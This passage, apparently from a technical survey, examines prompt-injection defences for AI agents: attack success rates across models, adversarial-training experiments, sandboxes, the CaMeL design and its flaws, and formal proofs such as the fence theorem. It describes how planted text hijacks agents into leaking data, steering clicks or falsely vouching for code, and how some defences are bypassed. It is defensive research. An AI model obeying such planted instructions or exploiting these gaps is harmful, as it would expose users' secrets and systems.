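| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks hidden in material the agent reads | Automated, rate per query | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Office tasks | Prepared attacks | 7.6% | PromptArmor |
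| Claude Fable 5.2 | Office tasks | Prepared attacks | 10.0% | PromptArmor |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Office tasks | Prepared attacks | 4.3% | PromptArmor |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Office tasks | Prepared attacks | 2.4% | PromptArmor |

Newer models resist injection much better. In OpenAI's test, the share of attacks that worked fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. PromptArmor's test, which OpenAI did not design, also shows a large drop, from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. So training makes a practical difference. Milanov and Khlaaf tested none of the newest models in the table, and their attack might well fail on some of them.

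It is harder to say how often attacks on a given model succeed. The success rate against GPT-6 Astra is 36 times as high in PromptArmor's test as in OpenAI's. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and tested it with GPT-Red's evaluations, so the model had probably been trained on similar attacks. PromptArmor, unlike OpenAI, has an incentive to report high success rates, and it advertises that its attacks succeed against leading models more often than those in other tests. Its margins of error are also wide enough that the order of Claude Fable 5.2 (10.0% ± 4.2 percentage points) and Astra (7.6% ± 3.8) could be due to chance.

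Milanov and Khlaaf repeatedly got Claude Opus 4.8 to run their program, although Anthropic had already published an attack success rate of only 2.09% for the model in its own coding test. Both results can be true, because the test averages over many attacks, most of which fail, whereas Milanov and Khlaaf developed one that worked and reused it. The older Opus 4.6 had scored 0% in coding. Anthropic's models are unlikely to have become easier to hijack since then. More likely, its test attacks improved.

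The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but a test of that size can miss a low success rate. If the scenarios were a random sample of what the model will face, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes in about one such test in twenty. Real attackers don't choose their inputs at random, so they could succeed more often than a random sample would suggest.

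Anthropic's safeguards hand some requests over to a different model from the one the user selected. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 ran on this fallback model.

### More training attacks, weaker defence

OpenAI attributes much of Astra's resistance to adversarial training, in which a model learns to resist attacks that an automated attacker has found. It used the same method on its Atlas browser. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which training on a larger collection of attacks usually did not produce a more resistant model.

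Two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, were tested against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and yielded 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and yielded 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith's lead was small.

He and colleagues then trained copies of each model on each collection, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy recordings of correct behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the tasks itself and receives a reward when it finishes the user's task without following the injected instructions. They tested every trained copy on 40 new tasks with three attacks it had not seen. One attack was static, and the other two were adaptive, with about 250 attempts at each task. The table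 gives each copy's result against the most effective of the three attacks.

| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |

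The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Only the first gap is large, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other gaps are one or two tasks out of 40, which chance could easily explain. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, adds that He and colleagues chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten an untrained Qwen3-4B, so the rates exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. All the agents in the table had adversarial training, so the result is not evidence that such training makes an agent easier to hijack than one without it.

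He and colleagues suspect that the attack tools get stuck on one trick. A tool rewarded for each success will find something that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and then repeat it in new words. Both tools have features that encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters.

To check this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each collected injection worked, and reduced the descriptions to a list of recurring techniques. Another language model graded, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a set of attacks from other sources. If a tool kept finding new techniques, its score should have risen as its collection grew. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or drifted down. He and colleagues also built a tool, PIPETTE,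 which earns an extra reward for a technique it has not used before, and its score reached about 0.60. These scores are rough because they depend on a language model's judgement, but the difference is large.

Agents trained with PIPETTE did better. Adaptive attackers hijacked them on between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model, and Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before training. Standard adversarial training can make agents complete fewer ordinary tasks. The untrained Llama model completed 40% of them, and its four trained copies completed between 15% and 30%. An agent can learn to avoid hijacking by giving up whenever its material looks suspicious, so a hijack rate means little without a measure of how much ordinary work the agent completes.

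These models are tiny compared with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and their rates do not predict how the larger models will behave. But the experiment gives a reason to discount any company's count of the attacks it has trained on, since thousands of them may be rewordings of the same trick.

### Three hundred attempts at one per cent

As with the printed signs, a low success rate may mean little when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 1% and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. All 300 attempts fail with probability 0.99^300, which is about 5%. At least one succeeds with probability

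1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

If attempts were independent, an attacker with success rate p would have a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts. OpenAI's reduction of the success rate from 3.77% to 0.21% would then raise the number of attempts needed for an even chance of success from about 18 to about 330. That is real progress against someone who has to send each attempt by hand to a company that is watching, but only a minor delay for someone who can post thousands of comments automatically.

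Real attempts are not independent, so the calculation can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the danger when some situations are much harder to attack than others. In the extreme case where an attack always works on 1% of tasks and never on the rest, the average success rate is 1%, but 300 attempts at the same task do no better than one. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show a milder form of this. A single attempt on the screen-operating agent succeeded 17.8% of the time, so at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The measured figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards, evidently because every attempt failed in some scenarios.

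The calculation underestimates the danger when attackers learn from failed attempts what the model detects, because their later attempts are then better than their first. Attackers can also practise in private, since anybody can buy access to the same agent. A company might then see only the attempt that had already worked in private. Milanov and Khlaaf note that an attacker can learn from a model's own answers which parts of an attack look unsafe.

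Attempts on different victims are also linked. Friendly Fire worked unchanged on four models from two companies, and thousands of developers may download the same poisoned library. If their agents share a weakness, the attack may succeed against many of them at once. A 1% rate could then mean a small chance of a very large incident rather than a regular occurrence of small ones.

A proof avoids these difficulties because it covers every input. As long as its trusted base is sound, an attacker gains nothing from more attempts, private practice or knowing exactly how the system works. A measured attack success rate of 0.21% means that some attacks work, and once an attacker finds a reliable one, the average no longer predicts how often that attacker will succeed.

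The measurements support a narrower version of Milanov and Khlaaf's claim. Better training has quickly made hijacking rare and difficult, but nothing published so far guarantees that it won't happen. A developer who gives an agent full access to the machine while it works on hostile code is relying only on the low rate of hijacking.

### What a sandbox leaves exposed

A person could approve every command instead of relying on the model, but people are poor at this. Anthropic has found that users approve 93% of permission requests, according to Cyber Security News (2026), and they can miss a harmful one among the harmless, as with SOPGuard's requests. Approving each step also defeats the purpose of an agent meant to work alone.

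Practitioners mostly recommend a sandbox. Straiker advises companies to sandbox their coding agents and stop them from running generated commands automatically. *The Friendly Fire Exploit* (2026), an article on a site about Codex, argues that the sandbox in Codex's default settings blocks the attack. A strict version puts the agent in a virtual machine that contains no passwords, access keys or anything else of value besides the code under review. The machine can contact only a short list of network addresses, and its owner deletes it after the review. The agent may still run the attacker's program, but this setup limits what the program can steal and where it can send data.

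Sandboxing a coding agent is the same approach as the camera partition on the Little Bird helicopter. A sandbox is conventional software, so engineers can specify its boundary and, with enough effort, prove that it holds. Most sandboxes that coding agents use today have no such proof. Milanov and Khlaaf list two vulnerabilities found in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026, and warn that an attacker who can already run code inside a sandbox is well placed to look for more. More verification could remove such flaws.

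The rules for granting exceptions to a sandbox matter as much as its restrictions. Codex's auto-review classifier decides on requests for more access than the sandbox normally allows. If it can grant them, the sandbox is only as secure as this learned component is reliable, however well engineers have built the rest. A fixed limit that no model can change is safer, but it will sometimes block legitimate work, such as downloading a package that the tests need.

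A sandboxed agent usually still needs a connection to its model, which runs on the maker's servers, and every other permitted address is a possible way out for data. Researchers used EchoLeak to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through a service on the approved list. The sandbox may also contain secret code worth stealing, for example when a company has an agent inspect its own unreleased product alongside a stranger's library.

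The agent's report has to leave the sandbox so that the developer can read it. A sandbox can guarantee that nothing else gets out, but not that the report is true. If text in a library causes the agent to report that the library is safe, the developer may install it on a machine without a sandbox. The AI Now Institute advises against letting any agent that reads untrusted data inform security decisions, even if the agent cannot run code.

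## The CaMeL design, which assumes the model will be deceived

A sandbox limits what a hijacked agent can reach, but the attacker still controls what the agent does inside it. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, aims to remove that control. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They assume that a model may obey instructions in untrusted text, and they build the rest of the system so that the attacker gains little if it does.

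### Two models and an interpreter

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but is never given emails, web pages or files. The quarantined model reads that material but has no tools. If the quarantined model summarises an email, the privileged model receives only a name for the summary, which it can use to have the software display the text.

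Debenedetti and colleagues found a weakness in this arrangement. Some values that the quarantined model extracts, such as email addresses, go straight into tool calls. Text in a document can cause the quarantined model to extract the attacker's address, and the privileged model cannot detect this because the address is never in its input.

CaMeL therefore keeps track of where values come from. The privileged model writes a complete program for the task, in a restricted version of Python, before either model has read any outside material. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, so it serves as a runtime monitor. (CaMeL's name for these tags is "capabilities", but they describe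 data, whereas seL4's capabilities grant access to objects.)

### Sending Bob his document

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses the CaMeL paper's main example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. From this request alone, the privileged model can write a program like this:

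```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker has planted text in the notes. The interpreter fetches the notes and tags them as untrusted. The quarantined model reads them, including the planted text, and answers the two questions. The program can require the second answer to be in the form of an email address, which rules out a paragraph of instructions but not the attacker's address. The interpreter tags both answers as untrusted because they came from the notes.

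The policy matters at the last line, which sends the email. In Willison's version, the software sends it immediately if the user's policies already mark the recipient's address as trusted, and otherwise asks the user to approve it. The software would therefore ask before sending anything to the attacker's address. A stricter policy could block the email without asking if the document's tags do not list the recipient as a permitted reader.

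The planted text cannot add a step to the program. An instruction to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, because no line of the program does that and the model that writes programs never sees the instruction. But the text can still swap one value for another that the policy permits. Bob receives the wrong document if the text names an old draft he is allowed to read, and a trusted colleague receives Bob's document if the text gives that colleague's address.

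### What the design guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define CaMeL's guarantee precisely. Let u be the trusted information, meaning the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and let d be everything the tools return. The privileged model writes a program π(u), which does not depend on d. The guarantee is that, for every d,

- the agent's tool calls follow one of the paths through π(u), and
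- each call satisfies the policy.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the first condition control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may determine which branch of an "if" the program takes, but only from branches the privileged model has already written.

CaMeL's security argument does not depend on how the quarantined model behaves, just as seL4's does not depend on the program in a partition. The design also resembles the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection, because the software fixes the structure of the task before any untrusted text arrives. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubted that prompt injection would ever have such a fix. CaMeL comes close to one, but it protects the system around the model, and the model itself remains as easy to deceive as before.

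The guarantee restricts the agent only as much as the program does. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a test in which the user asked a CaMeL agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, so whoever controlled the file could choose among all of them. With the policies switched off, two attacks succeeded this way, even though every tool call followed a path in the program.

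Even with good policies, CaMeL's guarantee does not cover every kind of harm. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) distinguishes authorisation security, in which forbidden actions never happen, from overall safety, which also covers harm done through permitted actions. CaMeL offers authorisation security, which does not rule out failures of overall safety such as Bob's wrong document.

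### An interpreter without a proof

CaMeL's trusted computing base includes the interpreter, the policies and the code that tags incoming data. Nobody has proved the interpreter correct. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has no theorem showing that its tracking is sound, and that its designers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. They studied the code and found several ways for information to flow untracked.

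One flaw is that the interpreter doesn't track the effects of steps the program skips. Suppose a program sets a note to "rich" and then changes it to "not rich" if the customer's bank balance is low. When the balance is low, the interpreter tags the note as derived from the balance. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the note stays untagged and the program is allowed to send it to anyone, even though it reveals that the balance is high. Another flaw is that an untrusted value can lose its tag when a program inserts it into longer text, which ordinary programs do constantly.

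Secrets can also leak through CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the interpreter and does not track tags. When a program fails, CaMeL has the privileged model try again. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal the answer to one more yes-or-no question about it, and enough retries can reveal the whole secret.

An attacker cannot write CaMeL's programs, and so can exploit the flaws mainly when the privileged model's own code happens to expose them. The flaws are also bugs in conventional software, which more verification can remove. Garby and colleagues built a different agent on an interpreter with machine-checked proofs, and their theorems rule out errors like these.

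### Tasks completed and attacks blocked

The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with prompt injections planted in the material that the agent reads. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, reproduce the CaMeL paper's results for two models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Kind of task | o4-mini: tasks completed | o4-mini: successful attacks | Gemini: tasks completed | Gemini: successful attacks |
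|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 62.5% | 1 of 144 | 52.8% | 0 of 144 |
| Office work | 81.4% | 0 of 574 | 53.8% | 0 of 574 |
| Messaging | 68.6% | 0 of 105 | 48.6% | 0 of 105 |
| Travel | 74.3% | 0 of 140 | 1.4% | 0 of 140 |

For comparison, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 78.4% of the 97 tasks with no defence and no attacks. CaMeL evidently lowered that rate a great deal and made travel tasks nearly impossible for the model.

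Garby and colleagues describe one of the few attacks that got past CaMeL in the original evaluation. The user asks the agent to make a payment according to a document whose contents an attacker has replaced with a different payment request. The designers regard this attack as outside CaMeL's threat model. The agent does exactly what the user asked, and only someone who knows which bill is genuine could tell that the payment is wrong.

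A low number of successful attacks on AgentDojo is weak evidence by itself that a defence works. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against GPT-5.5 in a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with no defence except the model's training, and none worked. They warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed. CaMeL's advantage over a well-trained model is the argument for control-flow integrity, which covers attacks that no benchmark contains.

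That argument rules out many attacks without any policy. Garby and colleagues found that, of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, 97 need a tool call or file read that the program for the user's task would never contain. The other 47 could succeed using the program's own steps, so blocking them depends on policies or on the quarantined model not being fooled.

CaMeL completes far fewer tasks when its policies are on. Garby and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks three times with each of two recent models. With the policies off, it completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 of 48 with MiMo-v2.5, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. With the policies on, none of the 588 attacks succeeded, but it completed only 18 of 48 runs with each model. Some of the attack runs never finished, and 48 runs is a small sample, but a fall in the average completion rate from about 69% to 37.5% is large.

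*SecureClaw* (2026), which describes a rival defence that lets the agent decide one step at a time, reports another disappointing rerun of CaMeL. An adapted version of CaMeL's released code completed 29 of the 97 tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, while a few succeeded against SecureClaw. Rivals have less reason than the designers to get the best out of CaMeL, so its true effect on task completion probably lies between their figures.

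CaMeL also uses more computing power. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. The quarantined model does the easier task, though, so it can be smaller and cheaper. Willison notes that it could even run on the user's computer, which would keep private files away from the company that runs the privileged model.

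### Planning without looking

Most of CaMeL's failures occur because the privileged model has to plan everything before it sees any data, not because of security rules. What a task requires often becomes clear only after the first tool call. An ordinary agent would read the result and add a step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that the privileged model wrote in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw programs request a machine's readings from certain dates, receive readings from other dates because the right ones were missing, and continue as if the dates matched.

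In their tests on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tests used no security policies, so the drop comes from having to plan without seeing untrusted data. It should keep shrinking as models get better at planning, but some tasks will remain out of reach. For example, if the user wants the agent to do whatever an email asks, the next step depends on untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper in which researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere acknowledge that such designs keep agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" in exchange for security.

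Agents that operate a computer's screen are a hard case for CaMeL because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model writes a program with branches for what might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

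Foerster and colleagues also showed how an attacker can exploit those branches, an attack they call branch steering. If a program closes cookie notices whenever they appear, an attacker can buy an ad that looks like one. The quarantined model misidentifies the ad as a cookie notice, the program clicks on it, and the browser goes to the attacker's site. Control-flow integrity holds because the click was already in the program. A policy is little help, because "click at this position" has no fixed meaning that a rule could check. Foerster and colleagues tried two defenses, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, and devised attacks that exposed the limits of both.

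Unlike a click, the web request it produces has a meaning, so later work checks the request instead. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes such a system, COBRA, which uses approved maps of a website to tell the site's operations apart. The paper leaves open how to judge free-form text inside a permitted request, and how to control programs that do not communicate through web requests or standard tool calls.

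TACIT, a system from Odersky and colleagues, lets an agent read untrusted text and choose its actions step by step instead of planning them in advance. The agent has to write its actions in a version of the programming language Scala, and the compiler rejects any code that could send confidential data to a place without permission to receive it. Using the same two models as the CaMeL paper, TACIT blocked all but one of 1,926 AgentDojo attacks. It completed 64.3% of the travel tasks with Gemini, compared with 1.4% for CaMeL, but only 52.9% of the office tasks with o4-mini, compared with 81.4% for CaMeL. Untrusted text can still change what the agent tries to do, so TACIT's protection depends on what the permissions allow.

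### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and companies increasingly use teams in which one agent delegates to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. One read a database, one sent messages, and the third coordinated them. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. An instruction planted in the database led the team to also email the applicants' details to an outsider.

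No agent broke its own rules. The coordinator treated the database's contents as untrusted, and its program did not change. But the program put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treats whatever the coordinator tells it as a request from its user. The planted instruction therefore reached a privileged model as trusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that whenever a team has a tool that returns untrusted data and at least two agents that can pass on what they read, some request will let that data shape an agent's program.

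The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model has no access to the data channel. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The extra restriction lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average. Multi-CaMeL extends the original interpreter and inherits its flaw with skipped steps, so the current code may not always enforce the separation.

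### Who writes the policies

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) examines what a company would need to change before relying on the design. One objection is that CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, though an attacker could trick an employee into pasting in a harmful one. Another is that CaMeL does not check what the agent tells the user, so a summary might repeat a planted instruction to forward a file, and the employee might follow it. The paper proposes filters for both problems that look for suspicious wording, which attackers can evade by rephrasing.

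Their proposals on side channels fit the design better. A program that fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number reveals the number to anyone who counts the visits. Errors that occur only for certain secrets, and differences in running time, can also leak information. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting such loops, turning errors into ordinary values that the program handles uniformly, and padding sensitive operations so that they always take the same time. They also recommend rewriting CaMeL's programs in a small, formally specified language and proving that secrets cannot affect public outputs. They report no experiments showing that their changes stop attacks.

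The policies are a continuing burden. Each tool needs one, and Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They propose writing the rules in a dedicated policy language and sorting actions by risk. Reading open data would need only a basic check, moving a file within the user's own account might need a quick confirmation, and sending money would need full checks and strong proof of identity. Users would then face fewer questions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

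Many useful policies also depend on facts that software can only estimate, such as whether a message is confidential. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a classifier estimates a 45% chance that one message is confidential and a 25% chance that another is. A rule that blocks any message above 50% lets an agent send out text based on both. But the chance that at least one is confidential is about 59% (1 − 0.55 × 0.75) if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not. Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the combined risk that holds however the estimates are related, and block the action if the bound is too high.

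Their calculation assumes that attackers cannot affect how often the classifier is wrong. This assumption is reasonable for a company's own files but doubtful for a document from a stranger, who can word it to mislead the classifier. A policy that relies on such a classifier puts a learned component back into the trusted computing base.

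## Machine-checked proofs about agents that read untrusted text

CaMeL's designers argued for its security without proving it, and other researchers later found flaws in its interpreter. In 2026 several groups proved theorems about similar agents and verified them with proof checkers. Nobody could prove that the language model in such an agent behaves well, so they needed properties that hold even when it behaves badly. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) lets the attacker choose how the model misbehaves and asks whether this can expose a secret that the agent would otherwise have kept.

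### Why noninterference is too strict

The classical definition of secrecy is noninterference, the demand that an observer's view never depend on secrets. Suppose an agent runs with secret s while an attacker supplies the text a, and let O(s, a) be everything the attacker then sees. Noninterference requires

O(s₁, a) = O(s₂, a)

for all secrets s₁ and s₂ and every text a. seL4's information-flow proof gives a guarantee of this kind, which suits partitions that should have nothing to do with each other.

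Noninterference does not suit an assistant. Suppose Alice wants her assistant to use her calendar to answer meeting requests. An outsider who asks to meet on Tuesday gets one reply if she is free and a different one if she is busy. The reply depends on secret information, so an assistant that works as intended violates noninterference.

The usual remedy is declassification, in which somebody writes a policy listing the secrets a program may release. This is practical for a program with one purpose, but an assistant gets a new purpose with every request and would need a new policy each time.

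In Garby and colleagues' programming language for agents, every value carries a label such as "untrusted" or "secret". They proved noninterference in Lean, meaning that information never flows against the labels, even in code that a language model writes during the run. The language makes exceptions explicit with a command called "endorse", which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. A further theorem shows that endorsing a value cannot expose secrets.

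They tested the agent on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Three of the tasks ask it to read a file and act on the contents, which no program in the language can do without endorsing something. Removing the endorsement command lowered completed runs from 36 to 30 out of 48 with the model Qwen3.7-plus, and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. With the command available, the agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks across three models. Both successful attacks used a falsified payment document, a trick that had also worked against CaMeL.

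If a program endorses nothing, the guarantee holds even when an attacker controls the model that wrote the program. In this agent, though, the planning model decides what to endorse. It decides before it sees any untrusted text, so an attacker cannot use that text to request an endorsement, but the theorems do not prevent the model from endorsing more than it should.

### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

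Dongol avoids lists of exceptions by comparing the real agent with an imaginary one, the reference agent. Both run under the same runtime monitor and follow the same plan, a fixed list of steps written before the agent reads anything untrusted. The reference agent's model also reads untrusted text, but treats it only as data and never obeys it.

Let V(s, b) be what the attacker sees when the reference runs with secret s and the attacker supplies the text b. In simplified form, the real agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂,

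O(s₁, a) ≠ O(s₂, a) for some a ⇒ V(s₁, b) ≠ V(s₂, b) for some b.

In other words, if an attacker can tell two secrets apart through injection, the attacker could also have done so with a model that never obeys untrusted text. The texts a and b may differ, so an injection is harmless by this standard if an email without an injection would have revealed as much.

Relative security comes from research on processors. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early, and attackers have used this to steal secrets. Researchers therefore ask whether a program leaks anything on such a processor that it would not leak on one that never guesses.

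The attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions, which tool call each of those texts produces, and the steps at which the model follows them (the schedule). The arguments of a call may contain anything in the agent's memory, including secrets. A proof that covers every such choice does not rely on the model's training.

### The summariser, the meeting and the reset code

In Dongol's simplest example, the agent reads the user's account number, then reads an email and summarizes it for the user. An attacker sends an email instructing the agent to fetch a page from the attacker's server and attach the account number to the request. The agent leaks because different account numbers produce different requests to the server, whereas the reference never fetches anything and so gives the attacker no way to tell account numbers apart.

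The same agent becomes secure with a fence, a rule that makes the monitor revoke certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. The model still follows the instructions in the email and requests the page, but the monitor blocks the request, so the attacker sees nothing. Since this plan never sends anything, the fenced agent even satisfies noninterference.

Another agent reads Alice's calendar and an email, and replies with the calendar if the email is a meeting request. An attacker sends an email that is not a meeting request but tells the agent to send the calendar anyway. The agent obeys, but it still counts as relatively secure because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by asking for a meeting. If Alice does not want strangers to see her calendar, the flaw is in the plan, and a better model following it would still send the calendar to anyone who asked for a meeting.

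Now suppose the agent also has a password reset code in memory, and an injection makes it send the code. No email makes the reference send it. An attacker can then distinguish two runs of the real agent that have the same calendar but different reset codes, but can't distinguish the same two runs of the reference, so relative security fails.

Dongol proves that if the reference reveals nothing beyond the calendar, and the real agent is relatively secure, then the real agent also reveals nothing beyond the calendar. Engineers can therefore check what a plan discloses without considering injection, and then prove relative security separately.

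The position of the fence matters. Consider an agent whose plan reads an email and a secret, and raises the fence itself by locking its tools:

- An early fence comes before the email. The agent is secure against every attack in the model.
- A middle fence comes between the email and the secret. An injection cannot send the secret, but before the lock it can send whatever was already in the agent's memory.
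- A late fence comes after both, so an injection can send the secret before the lock.

Approvals have a similar weakness. If the user approves the next use of the email tool, an injection can make the agent use that approval to send the attacker's message instead. Approving one exact message limits the injection to making the agent send that message slightly early. An attacker who can measure the timing then learns whether they guessed the approved message correctly, but one who sees only the messages learns nothing new.

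### The fence theorem

The early fence works for far more than one agent. Dongol's fence theorem covers every plan that can be written in a small language with reads, tool calls, calculations, branches and loops, on these conditions:

- The monitor revokes every tool that an injection can call, at or before the first untrusted read.
- Nothing later in the run restores any of those tools.
- Each injection is a single tool call.
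- The schedule on which the model obeys is fixed in advance, so it cannot depend on a secret or on the monitor's answers.

Under these conditions, the agent is relatively secure on every run that ends, against an attacker who sees the content and order of its messages but not their timing.

The proof compares the real agent with a reference agent, step by step. When the real agent takes a step of the plan, the reference takes the same step and the monitor gives both the same answer. When the real agent makes an injected call, it must already have read something untrusted, so the monitor has revoked the tool and refuses the call. The attacker sees nothing, the real agent's memory does not change, and the reference takes no step. Every run of the real agent therefore has a matching run of the reference with the same secrets, the same attacker text and the same visible messages.

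The argument is short, and a careful engineer might have believed its conclusion without a proof, so the proof is useful mostly for showing which conditions are needed. For example, an agent that handles one request after another has to get its tools back eventually. If the monitor restores them while an old email is still in the model's context, the model can later follow instructions in that email. The monitor can avoid this by restoring the tools only when the agent starts a fresh session. For an agent that runs endlessly, Dongol also has to assume that the model cannot follow such instructions forever without returning to the plan.

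The SpAIware attack, reported in 2024, shows why the session must be fresh. A web page or document made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory, and later conversations loaded it. In Dongol's model of the attack, a leak occurs despite a fence because the fence treats the memory as part of the session. If loading the memory also counts as an untrusted read, the theorem applies again.

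The condition about single calls matters too, because an injected program can leak a secret without calling a tool. Suppose that the plan sends a stored email back to its author, and the injected program copies a secret over that email. The fence has no call to block, and the plan itself sends the secret. A second theorem covers injected programs if they run on a separate copy of the memory and the fence blocks their reads as well as their calls.

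The hardest condition to meet in practice is that the fence must cover every tool an injection can call. The monitor decides from the tool and its arguments, so it cannot distinguish the plan's requests from an injection's. If the plan needs to send an email after reading one, the monitor must allow that tool, and an injection can then use it too unless something else prevents this. The fence theorem therefore gives its strongest protection to agents that do nothing visible to outsiders after reading untrusted text. Trail of Bits' proposed rule for browser agents, which forbids requests once the agent has read from two origins, limits what agents can do in much the same way.

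### Twenty-five verdicts and their limits

Dongol judged 25 small agents with various defences. Ten passed, nine leaked, and the result for the other six depended on what the attacker could see or on further assumptions. Most of the passes cover only the example attack, not every possible injection. The definitions and proofs take up about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker like Lean and Rocq. Claude Code helped generate them, Isabelle checked every proof, and people compared each definition and theorem in the paper with its formal version.

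Some of the negative results concern popular defences. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it, fails for every possible marking in the worst case, where the attacker can choose a model that ignores the mark. Real models may respect the marks most of the time. A formal model of CaMeL's ordinary tags also leaks information if the plan sends "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer. Neither number is secret, but an injection can make the choice between them reveal secret information. Dongol did not test CaMeL's stricter mode, which is designed to prevent this.

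The theorems' largest limit is that they assume a fixed plan. They do not cover an agent whose model reads a page and then decides what to do next, which is how most browser assistants and coding agents work. They also assume that the plan is what the user wanted, so they do not cover planner mistakes. The model's intended work counts as part of the plan, so when the plan asks for a summary, the proof assumes that the model computes it correctly. The main theorem therefore does not cover an email that tricks the model into writing a false summary.

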